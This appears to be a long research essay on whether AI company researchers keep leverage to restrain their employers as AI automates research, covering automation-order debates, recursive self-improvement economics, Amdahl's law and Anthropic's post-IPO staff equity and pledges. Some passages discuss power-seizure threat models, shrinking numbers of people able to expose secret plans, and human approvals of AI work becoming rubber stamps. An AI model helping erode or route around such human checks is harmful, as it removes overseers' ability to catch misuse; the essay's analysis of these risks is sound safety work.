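In a comment on *ai safety has 12 months left* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one reader suggested that companies may fund safety research only to please their star capabilities researchers, the people who make the models more powerful. If so, investors and managers don't care much about the safety work itself, and it would make little difference whether AI could do it, because safety researchers would have no leverage of their own to lose. The commenter thought that things would change only when AI replaced the stars, and that by then it would be too late because AI systems would be making the decisions.

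This objection is strong. A walkout by safety staff alone might barely slow a company's research, and in the short run it might even speed it up. mhdempsey half concedes the point in a footnote, writing that safety people benefit from the willingness of more highly valued researchers to leave over safety. But if safety staff's leverage depends on these researchers, the deadline in the post is wrong. How fast AI learns a junior safety researcher's job would matter less than how long the more valued researchers remain hard to replace and keep caring about safety. Both could last longer than a year, though their concern for safety could also end sooner.

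Another commenter doubted that safety research would still matter once AI could do one of the world's most complex jobs. This assumes that AI will take over the whole job at once, but AI may well take over different parts at different times. OpenAI's agents, for instance, were much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. A company could stop needing most of its safety staff while the hardest safety problems remained unsolved.

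A third commenter called the claim that safety researchers have no leverage "really, really false" and listed things they could do, such as talking to local journalists or advising law firms that sue AI companies. The person who made the claim replied that it was only about leverage from scarce talent. The two hardly disagree, because these tactics depend on what researchers know, not on how hard they are to replace.

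### Whether researchers lose their leverage first or last

Lovely expects researchers to lose their leverage before everyone else does. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the best-developed case for the opposite order. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that a researcher's job involves much more than reasoning. Using a US government survey that lists the tasks in each occupation, it classified 14 of medical scientists' tasks and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. It then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations and got a similar result. Much of the work involved handling equipment or using a computer in complicated ways.

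Epoch AI argues that to replace researchers, AI systems would need to act independently, coordinate with human teams and keep a complicated project on course over a long period. By the time they could do all this well, they could also do most routine jobs, so AI would automate a large share of ordinary work before it fully took over research.

Medical scientists, however, are a poor guide to AI researchers, because the most important task on medical scientists' list is handling toxic materials safely, while AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Only the demands for independence, coordination and long attention carry over, and AI has become better at meeting these since Epoch AI made its argument. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems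 from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. It is digital, and its many clear measures of success make it easier to train AI systems to do it. AI companies also have unmatched data on how their own staff work, and automating the research would give them a major advantage over competitors. Stix and colleagues add that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so it has the most to gain from automating their work.

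Epoch AI believes AI companies should earn more by automating ordinary office work than by automating research, because the US spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. That is a good account of what the companies will sell, but they can also use AI agents in their own laboratories, and doing so doesn't require them to persuade a customer, change a law or wait for another firm to reorganise. Even if AI became able to do a researcher's job and an accountant's in the same month, the researcher would probably be affected first.

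On balance, the case that AI will replace researchers before other workers seems stronger, but it may not hold for every researcher. AI could automate coding early but not match researchers' taste until it has taken over many other jobs. A few people with exceptional taste might then be among the last workers in the economy whose refusal would hurt an employer, long after most of their colleagues had lost that power.

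If AI does replace researchers first, many other people will still be able to refuse to cooperate. A company that could run millions of AI researchers would still depend on people to make chips and to build and power data centres. A leader who wanted to turn that company's AI against the state would face soldiers and officials who had not yet been replaced. Chan and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize power, but only "in the longer run", as it takes over key functions of the state.

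The length of this interval depends on how much AI progress speeds up once AI does the research. Economists who study this use *r*, roughly the number of times the effective AI research workforce doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Electricians and officials might then be able to refuse for only a short time after researchers no longer could.

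Epoch AI doubts that progress would speed up so much, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and neither can fully replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input substitutes for another with the elasticity of substitution. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argues that a similar figure for AI research would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold. In the standard model, if ideas and experiments matter equally at the start, an unlimited supply of AI researchers working with the same chips could speed up research by at most

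0.5^(−0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 5 times

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, as Epoch AI admits. But if it is near 0.7, companies would need many more chips to do research much faster, and the people who make and install those chips would keep their leverage for years after most researchers had lost theirs.

If AI researchers lost their leverage before other workers did, the public would have trouble noticing. Shops and offices might look much as they did before, while inside a few companies the people best placed to raise an alarm had lost influence or could no longer follow the work. Electricians and soldiers could still refuse to cooperate, but they might not learn until later that there was anything to refuse.

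If researchers were the last workers to be replaced, the public would have plenty of warning. Epoch AI expects waves of disruption in the labour market to change public opinion profoundly before AI transforms science, so governments might impose controls while companies still needed their staff. But by then most other workers would have lost their bargaining power. A few thousand researchers would be among the only people who could still hurt a company by stopping work, and everyone else would have to rely on votes and the law.

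### Being needed and being willing

All of this assumes that staff would refuse if they could, but Lovely's own account of DeepMind contains evidence against it. By 2017 DeepMind's founders had become increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and they tried to break away. Few people in the industry were harder to replace, but Google offered them and their staff higher pay and larger share awards rather than give up control, and they stayed.

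Staff whom a company needs may also have reasons other than pay for not refusing. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, publicly criticised mass surveillance while Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over how it could use the company's models. But Lovely noted in May 2026 that Dean had remained silent about Google's agreement to allow "any lawful use" of its AI in classified work. People in his position may decide that they can do more good by staying on good terms with the company, or that the contract is better than the alternatives. Others may never see a single decision bad enough to justify giving up a career, because each step goes only slightly further than the one before.

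How much this damages the argument depends on what kind of misuse staff are supposed to prevent. A plan that depends on secrecy can fail even if nearly everyone goes along with it. In the example of the hidden loyalty, each person had a 98% chance of staying silent, but if fifty people knew, the plan was more likely than not to come out. When newspapers have already reported a military contract, disclosure adds little, so staff can stop the contract only if enough of them refuse at once, because if one engineer in fifty refuses, the other forty-nine can do her share.

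Staff may therefore be a better check on conspiracies than on unpopular policies, and automation threatens to weaken both checks. It reduces the number of people who have to know a secret, and it makes a mass refusal easier for the company to withstand.

Past behaviour may also understate how much staff restrain their companies, since they can do so without refusing anything. An executive who expects an uproar may drop an idea before mentioning it to anyone. It is hard to say how often this happens, because an idea dropped that early leaves no record.

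## The view that companies will go on needing their researchers

If staff can restrain their companies only until AI replaces them, it matters whether AI ever replaces them completely. Some economists and computer scientists expect people to go on doing an essential part of research for a long time, and even a small part might be enough to keep a company dependent on them.

The economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that production is like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth therefore can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI's abilities will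 keep growing very rapidly, but expects this to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

Some historical evidence supports him. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary study of the American economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, and argue that weak links keep this from causing explosive growth. Epoch AI similarly argues that researchers have been automating their programming for years, first with ready-made software libraries and then with AI tools, without dramatically speeding up scientific discovery. But it wrote this around the time of GPT-4.5, when AI coding tools could do much less than they can now.

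### The steps that people might keep

Choosing what to try is the part of AI research most likely to hold back automation, because research taste is slow to learn and small experiments can mislead. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One pointed out that some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers may do nothing for GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Some of the feedback that teaches research taste therefore comes only from large, expensive runs, and an AI system can't practise on millions of those as it can on coding problems.

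METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, and each one per cent gain took very roughly 16 hours of human work. Even two of the most active contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

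*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps with research to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches, but after that it soon contributes less. This protects researchers only if agents' abilities grow slowly, and better models can do tasks that earlier ones couldn't.

The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much better than people AI could become at choosing experiments. One thought that many people already do it very well, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can do it. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, so better choices could help enormously. If the second researcher is right, a company has more to gain from training AI to choose experiments well.

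Companies may also need people to control the AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, and that people can and should remain in control of it. When machines take over a task, its value tends to fall, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Narayanan adds in slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. Likewise, an AI system might do well on tests of research skill and still be a poor substitute for a researcher.

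Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI improves slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because developers can't let them practise freely on real roads. In AI research, a small experiment is like a game of chess, since it is easy to repeat and produces a score. A large training run is more like driving, because it costs a great deal of money and a fault may appear only after release. On this reasoning, companies would need people longest for large training runs and releases, where somebody has to answer for mistakes.

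But Narayanan and Kapoor mainly address how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI, and they say their argument would hold however much progress in AI methods sped up. Their argument is therefore compatible with a future in which AI companies no longer need researchers but most other employers still need their staff.

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with earlier technologies. It says that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people would work on controlling AI, though that might occupy far fewer people than the research once did.

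### Scarce computing power and weak feedback loops

Forethought asked five researchers to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would give the company 900 times as much mental labour, but the researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster. Most thought the main constraint would be the time it takes to run experiments on limited computing power. One said there was already a backlog of experiments.

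A shortage of computing power is a good reason to expect slower progress, but not to expect companies to go on needing people. In Forethought's imaginary company, computing power was still scarce even though AI did all the work. The shortage makes research taste more valuable, because a company that can run few experiments has to choose them well, but this gives people leverage only as long as they choose better than AI does.

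Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress can keep accelerating by itself. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the result "self-sustaining" if progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. That requires

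return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1

They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort behind it have both been growing about threefold a year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

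Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over that period, Anthropic's engineers began reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably further below the threshold.

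They admit that the calculation is fragile. Chan and colleagues' range for *r*, which measures much the same thing as the return to research, goes up to 1.9. At that value, the threshold would fall to about 8%, just below the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the feedback is strengthening. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which a 2026 model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of them say they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

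Whether progress sustains itself is also a different question from whether companies need their researchers. A company could replace every researcher, fall short of the threshold, and keep improving its models by buying more chips. It could also pass the threshold while depending on the few hundred researchers it already had, because the test assumes that the number of people stays constant.

### Amdahl's law and the last human step

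A small human share of the work can matter a great deal. Amdahl's law, a formula that computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, shows why:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here *h* is the share of the original work that people still do at their old speed, and *s* is how many times faster AI does the rest. Suppose a project used to take 100 weeks and AI works 50 times as fast as people.

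| Share people still do | Weeks of human work | Weeks of AI work | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

With people doing 20% of the original work, the company spends more than 90% of its time waiting for them. Even infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only from 4.6 to 5. The formula assumes the steps happen one after another, so a company that gave its AI other useful work during the wait would do somewhat better. The 20% has to be a share of everything researchers used to do, not just coding.

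Judging by the table, leverage may rise before it collapses. If nobody else can do the human part, the withdrawal cost is 100% in both of the first two rows, because no project gets finished without people. But the company loses more progress when it is moving faster. In a one-week walkout, it loses 4.6 weeks of progress at the old pace when people do 20% of the work, and 14.5 weeks when they do 5%. Fewer people may also be doing that work, which would give each of them more leverage. Once AI can do the last step equally well, the company loses nothing from a walkout.

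In practice, researchers' leverage may fall less abruptly, because AI may be able to do the last step badly before it can do it well. During a strike, a company could then use AI for that step and accept worse results. The 50% loss from withdrawal in *AI 2027* fits a company in roughly this position.

The same arithmetic gives the company a strong reason to automate the last human step. When people do 5% of the work, doubling the AI's speed raises the overall speed-up only from 14.5 to 16.8, while training the AI to do the remaining 5% raises it to 50. The company therefore gains more from replacing the last researchers as they become more valuable, and a threat to strike gives it another reason to do so quickly.

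Scarce computing power would weaken this incentive. Suppose that 15 of the original 100 weeks are experiments that nothing can speed up, and people do 5 weeks of work. The speed-up is again 4.6, but replacing the people raises it only to 6. Researchers might then keep their jobs for longer, because the company would gain so little by replacing them. But their refusal would also set the company back less than it would one with ample computing power.

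### Whether the last step disappears

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that AI will eventually automate bottleneck work, which is work the economy must keep expanding if growth is to continue without the price of that work soaring. Restrepo gives science as a likely example. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

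Suppose that people alone did one kind of bottleneck work. That work would stay the same size while everything AI did expanded, so it would become more and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth using computing power to do it too, however much that took. Restrepo concludes that only supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and live performance, could remain exclusively human.

In Restrepo's model, workers' pay rises and then collapses only if companies have plenty of computing power but don't yet know how to automate a task. The people who can do the task then earn a premium, which vanishes when somebody finds out how to automate it. If companies know how to automate the task but lack computing power, they wait until automating it is worth the cost, and pay levels off at the price of the computing power that would replace the worker.

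That price also limits workers' leverage after automation. If researchers walked out, a company would lose only the computing power it needed to replace them. This might still hurt an AI company that was short of chips, because the replacements would take chips away from experiments. But Restrepo concludes that, in the world he describes, half of all people could stop working without noticeable harm to the economy.

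The result assumes that AI can do all work, which those who expect people to remain necessary doubt, and it gives no date. In *AI and the Research Team* (2026), Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, considers what might happen before AI reaches that point. He models a laboratory with one leader, who supplies judgement, and a team that carries out the research. AI makes research cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it, but each piece of research needs fewer people. He proves that the team can grow and then shrink, but can't do either more than once.

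In his benchmark case, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, and doubling the amount of research a laboratory does raises its output by about half. With those values, his formulas give a team 2.2 times its original size when AI does half the tasks and 6.5 times when AI does 93%. The team then shrinks to nothing as AI takes over the last 7%, leaving only the leader and the AI.

Under the same formulas, if a tenth of the tasks could never be automated, the team would grow to more than six times its original size and stay there. The cut-off between a large staff and a single person is about 7%, so the outcome in this model depends on a few per cent of the work, which nobody can measure accurately in advance.

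Fourie estimates that team sizes in fields where AI could do everything will peak around 2028, if researchers eventually adopt it fully. If adoption settles between 80% and 100% of the tasks, they peak in only half of his simulations. He found no detectable effect of AI on team sizes up to 2025, which he thinks is because researchers had barely begun to use coding agents. Artificial intelligence is not among the seven fields that he expects to peak first, but he ranks fields by how much physical work their published papers involve, which may be a poor guide to a frontier company. His model also assumes that a laboratory can buy as much AI labour as it wants at a fixed price. A company short of chips couldn't expand its research so freely, so its team might never grow nearly as large.

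### Needed for the work or kept as a formality

Companies may employ researchers they don't need. Fourie notes that people's preferences can keep a laboratory's staff larger than its output requires. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish whether AI could replace researchers at the same cost from whether companies have replaced them, since slow adoption or regulation might keep people in their jobs. A company that still has a thousand researchers may therefore lose almost nothing if they stopped working.

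The law might require companies to keep some of their researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators already limit how fast AI spreads in dangerous uses, for instance through the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. If a rule required a qualified person to approve every large training run, that person could stop a run by refusing to sign, even if AI had done all the research. But if the company could appoint somebody else the next day, the refusal would delay the run by only a day. And if the rule was the company's own policy, managers could drop it when it became inconvenient, as OpenBrain's managers did with their checks in one ending of *AI 2027*.

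Amdahl's law applies to approvals as well. If people spend 5 of the original 100 weeks reviewing the work, the speed-up is 14.5. If the company cuts their review to one week, the speed-up rises to about 34, even though a person still approves the work. The company therefore gains a lot of speed if reviewers sign whatever the AI gives them. A rule requiring human approval would give reviewers real leverage only if they could take as long as they needed, understood what they were reading, and did not owe their positions to the managers whose work they were approving.

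## Two views of whose side staff with shares would take

A company might need its researchers for years and still have little to fear from them, if they own enough of it to share its goals. Some people expect shares to make staff loyal, because anything that slows the company down makes them poorer. Others point out that many of the staff joined because they worried about AI, and that their shares have now made them rich enough to act on that worry.

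Anthropic is a good case for comparing the two views because it says it hires people for their sense of public purpose, and it has made them very rich. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its roughly 5,300 employees, excluding the seven founders, then held equity worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each.

### The case that staff would side with the company

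Leaving is expensive. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, said that Anthropic had lost very few employees and that its staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. A New York Times analysis, described in Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, found that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once the options vested. If the options vest evenly over four years, a common arrangement, each month at the company is worth about $1.4 million to that employee.

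Low attrition is weak evidence for this view, because people also stay in jobs they enjoy or at companies they think are behaving well.

Staff who stay may still lose money if the company becomes more cautious. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing, Anthropic warned investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a broader warning from the same document, that decisions may conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Companies disclose risks partly to protect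 themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic listed 88 of them, so these warnings should not be read as forecasts.

A fall in the share price would also hurt everyone else at the company. Suppose an engineer persuades Anthropic to shelve a product, and the shares fall by 1%. The average employee loses $440,000, and the staff as a whole lose $2.3 billion. The engineer's own loss may not be enough to deter her, but she also has to keep working with thousands of colleagues she has made poorer.

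Shares may also change what people believe. Someone with $44 million in a company will find it easier to accept that its models are safe enough, or that a competitor would do worse. This effect is hard to detect because the people it affects would sincerely deny it. It is also the most worrying possibility for anyone who relies on staff to raise the alarm, because employees who see no danger won't report any, even if they are free to speak.

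### The case that staff would side with the public

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told investors before the listing that a key to its success was hiring people "oriented toward the public benefit", and that it had turned down very talented engineers who didn't fit its culture. Chief executives usually praise their staff to investors, but the early recruits had less reason than most to expect a fortune. Weinberg notes that Anthropic had sales of only about $41 million in 2023, so those who joined in 2024 could hardly have foreseen a company worth $1.5 trillion. Lillian Li, a technology investor who met its executives in 2023, remembered "very earnest and sincere people".

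Some staff with shares evidently still worry about AI despite their wealth. In July 2026 several early employees signed a petition urging the US government to lead an effort to "pace" AI development. One was Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training Anthropic's models and has probably gained more from the company's growth than almost anyone except its founders. He wrote that AI itself was now doing some of the work, and that a rapid acceleration in its abilities might be dangerous for society.

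But the petition asked the government to slow down the whole industry, which would not put Anthropic behind its competitors and might cost its shareholders little. Joseph's signature therefore shows that he sees a danger, but not that he would accept a loss that fell on Anthropic alone.

The argument from motives also applies to a shrinking proportion of the staff. More than four in five of Anthropic's current employees joined after 2024. Weinberg reports that the company has been seeking people with more typical technology backgrounds and business ambitions, and that it plans to hire more salespeople. Someone who joined in 2026 could reasonably expect to become rich, and may have joined for that reason. But the early staff probably have disproportionate influence, since they own the most equity and many hold senior jobs.

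Staff who have sold enough shares to live on could also find it easier to dissent, and some of Anthropic's staff have had chances to sell. In 2025 the company let people who had been there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, and no more than $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Anthropic arranged a much larger sale in April 2026.

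Both sides can accept all of this and still disagree about how much another $20 million matters to somebody who already has $20 million. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. If so, an employee who gives up half of a $44 million fortune loses as much satisfaction as one who gives up half of $440,000, and being rich makes it no easier to resign. If satisfaction levels off faster, the rich employee finds it easier. Nobody has measured which is true of AI researchers, and it surely varies from one to another.

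Forfeiting equity can also make a protest more effective, because outsiders have good reason to believe that an employee who gives up $20 million means what she says. Large unvested grants therefore make staff less likely to resign in protest, but more convincing if they do.

### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic's filing gives totals for the staff but doesn't reveal what any ordinary employee owns. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At the offer price, these come to

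1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion

The $232 billion estimate comes from the television network CNBC, and the share counts in the filing support it. The estimate is before tax and includes awards that staff could still forfeit.

The filing also shows how much of the option wealth had vested. On 30 June 2026 staff had gains of $98.2 billion on their options, of which $50.1 billion, or 51%, had vested, according to International Business Times. By 30 September the vested part was $73 billion out of $119 billion, or 61%, and the unvested part had fallen from about $48 billion to $46 billion. On the whole, staff with options were becoming freer to leave as they became richer. Recent recruits whose awards are mostly restricted stock units may not have become any freer.

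Estimates of how the wealth divides among individuals disagree. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that, before the listing, The Observer cited Hill's figure of about 50 early employees who might own more than $100 million each. After the listing, Hill put the number at about 600. Expansión's *La salida a bolsa de Anthropic generará nuevos multimillonarios* (2026) describes a CNBC calculation that gave at least 400. The research firm Sacra's estimate of how many people had at least $1 million in vested equity was barely half of Hill's figure for equity of all kinds.

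| Estimate | Above $1 million | Above $10 million | Above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, before the listing | about 4,200 | about 1,200 | about 50 |
| CNBC, at the offer price | not given | not given | at least 400 |
| Hill, after the listing | about 5,100 | about 2,800 | about 600 |
| Sacra, vested equity only | about 2,800 | not given | not given |

Hill's earlier estimate is hard to reconcile with the filing. If 3,000 people had less than $10 million each and 1,200 had less than $100 million each, together they owned at most $150 billion. The top 50 would have to own the other $80 billion or so, an average of $1.6 billion each. Hill's later figures fit the total much better, though they still come from a model.

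Sacra and Hill disagree less than they seem to. Sacra included former employees, valued Anthropic at $1.35 trillion rather than $1.5 trillion, and counted only vested equity. Most of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than two years, so many could own more than $1 million in total equity but much less in vested shares. Sacra's measure is better for judging who can afford to resign, because unvested shares are no use to someone who has left.

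To turn vested equity into cash, staff have to wait until the lock-up lets them sell, pay the exercise price of their options and find buyers. For an employee with $44 million in fully vested equity, the terms of Anthropic's lock-up allowed sales of up to $4.4 million on the first day of trading and would allow another $15.4 million after the company publishes its results for 2026. The remaining $24.2 million would stay locked up for longer. Staff who want to sell early in 2027 have a particular reason to avoid bad publicity for the company beforehand, and are in a better position to speak out once they have sold.

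OpenAI also pays its staff heavily in equity. Its $2.3 billion of stock-based compensation in the first quarter of 2026 is an accounting cost for that period, not the total value of what its staff own, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's $232 billion.

### What a pledge to charity changes

Many of Anthropic's employees have promised some of their shares to charities of their choice. The company has agreed to add three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every one that newer staff pledge. According to an AI-written panel of answers in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, the higher rate applies to employees hired before 17 May 2024, who can pledge up to half of their vested shares, while those hired later can pledge up to a quarter.

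The pledges seem to favour the view that staff would side with the public, since someone giving away half her fortune has less of her own money at stake. Suppose two employees each have $44 million in fully vested equity and each pledges the maximum. The table leaves out tax and exercise costs.

| | Employee keeps | Employee pledges | Company adds | Employee's loss if shares fall 10% | Charities' loss if shares fall 10% |
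|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $44m | $0 | $0 | $4.4m | $0 |
| Early hire | $22m | $22m | $66m | $2.2m | $8.8m |
| Later hire | $33m | $11m | $11m | $3.3m | $2.2m |

The pledge halves the early hire's own exposure to the share price, but her charities now have $88 million that depends on it. If the price falls 10%, she and her charities together lose $11 million, compared with the $4.4 million she would have lost if she had pledged nothing. If she values a dollar for her charities at more than 25 cents of her own money, the pledge gives her more reason to worry about the share price. For the later hire, the threshold is 50 cents.

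This weakens the argument that wealth makes it easier to be brave. A generous person may have all the money she wants for herself and still think of more good to do with more of it. She can tell herself, perhaps correctly, that keeping quiet will pay for malaria nets. Suppose an early hire leaves before $22 million of her equity vests, and she would have pledged half of it to charity once it vested. She loses $11 million for herself, but her charities lose $44 million, including the company's match.

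Her exposure ends once the charity has received and sold the shares. That will take a while, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Anthropic said in its filing that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September. Some press reports put the reserve at 934 million shares, which may include room for later pledges. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match might be worth $53 billion. That ratio of about 2.3 to one suggests that roughly two-thirds of the pledged money came from early hires. The $23 billion is less than a tenth of what the staff own, so most of their wealth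 still depends on the share price.

TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. A researcher who wanted Anthropic to slow down for safety might therefore have to weigh that against funding for safety research elsewhere. The recipients could face a similar conflict if they criticised the company. The separate Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds nearly 850 million shares, so it also benefits when the price rises. If the company's valuation rises by more than half from the offer price, the board can increase the fund's stake by up to two percentage points.

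Pledging also brings votes on certain special matters, and thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose most of the company's directors. The staff who have promised the most to charity therefore have the most say in whether to override the body that is supposed to protect the public's interest. This arrangement is sensible if their pledges have made them more independent of the company, but it could remove a check if they mainly trust the founders.

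The founders have made a bigger promise, to give away 80% of their equity, or about $112 billion at the offer price. Mother Jones' *The Anthropic IPO was a massive wealth transfer* (2026) reports that the filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions", and takes the wording as a sign that the founders were softening their commitment. It may only be lawyers' caution, since a company has to tell investors whether a promise is legally binding. Still, the historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

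Even if the founders keep their promise, they won't lose control. Mint reports that each can sell or give away 98% of the stock they owned at the listing and still vote on the founders' controlling share. Amodei wrote in January that the leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*), but the pledges cover only the wealth.

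### Whether caution costs shareholders

The argument that shares make staff side with the company assumes that caution lowers the share price. A test came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed, when Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pretraining, the first stage, would begin in January instead of November, or later if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision. He called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

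Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. Staff gained about $42 billion on the 2.9 billion options and other awards in the filing, an average of $8 million per person.

The rise in the share price doesn't show that investors like delays. It may have had unrelated causes, such as the mood of the market or other news about the company. Amodei also announced the delay in a long essay that called for mandatory safety testing and an industry-wide slowdown, which might help Anthropic if it held back competitors. The shares were also volatile. On their first day, with no delay involved, they fell 13%, from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close.

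A rough calculation suggests that the effect of a six-week delay would be too small to see. If the delay simply pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discounted future profits at 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less:

1 − 1.1^(−6/52) ≈ 0.011

The average employee would lose about $480,000, but the drop in the share price would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes, since the price can rise or fall by more than 10% in a day. The delay would cost much more if a competitor used the six weeks to take the lead and kept Anthropic's customers. Investors evidently didn't expect that, or they expected something else to outweigh it.

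The test does provide evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that any concession to safety makes the staff visibly poorer. Thezvi had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Anthropic then did slow down, if only briefly, and its shareholders were richer by the end of the day. An employee who had argued for the delay beforehand would not have faced angry colleagues.

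A delay that staff forced on the company might affect the share price very differently. When a chief executive announces a pause, investors can take it as a sign that he is in control and that the company is strong enough to wait. If a researcher brings about the same pause by resigning or leaking a document, investors learn that the company had meant to go ahead and that someone who had seen the model thought it shouldn't.

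## How much AI research is now done without people

Whatever their shares incline them to do, staff can use their labour as leverage only while the company needs it. *AI 2027* and its critics had to guess when that would stop being true. In 2026 the companies began to publish relevant figures, and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, collected many of them in November. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research from people to AI agents, and divides it into execution, review and decision-making, which covers both choosing directions and giving authorisation.

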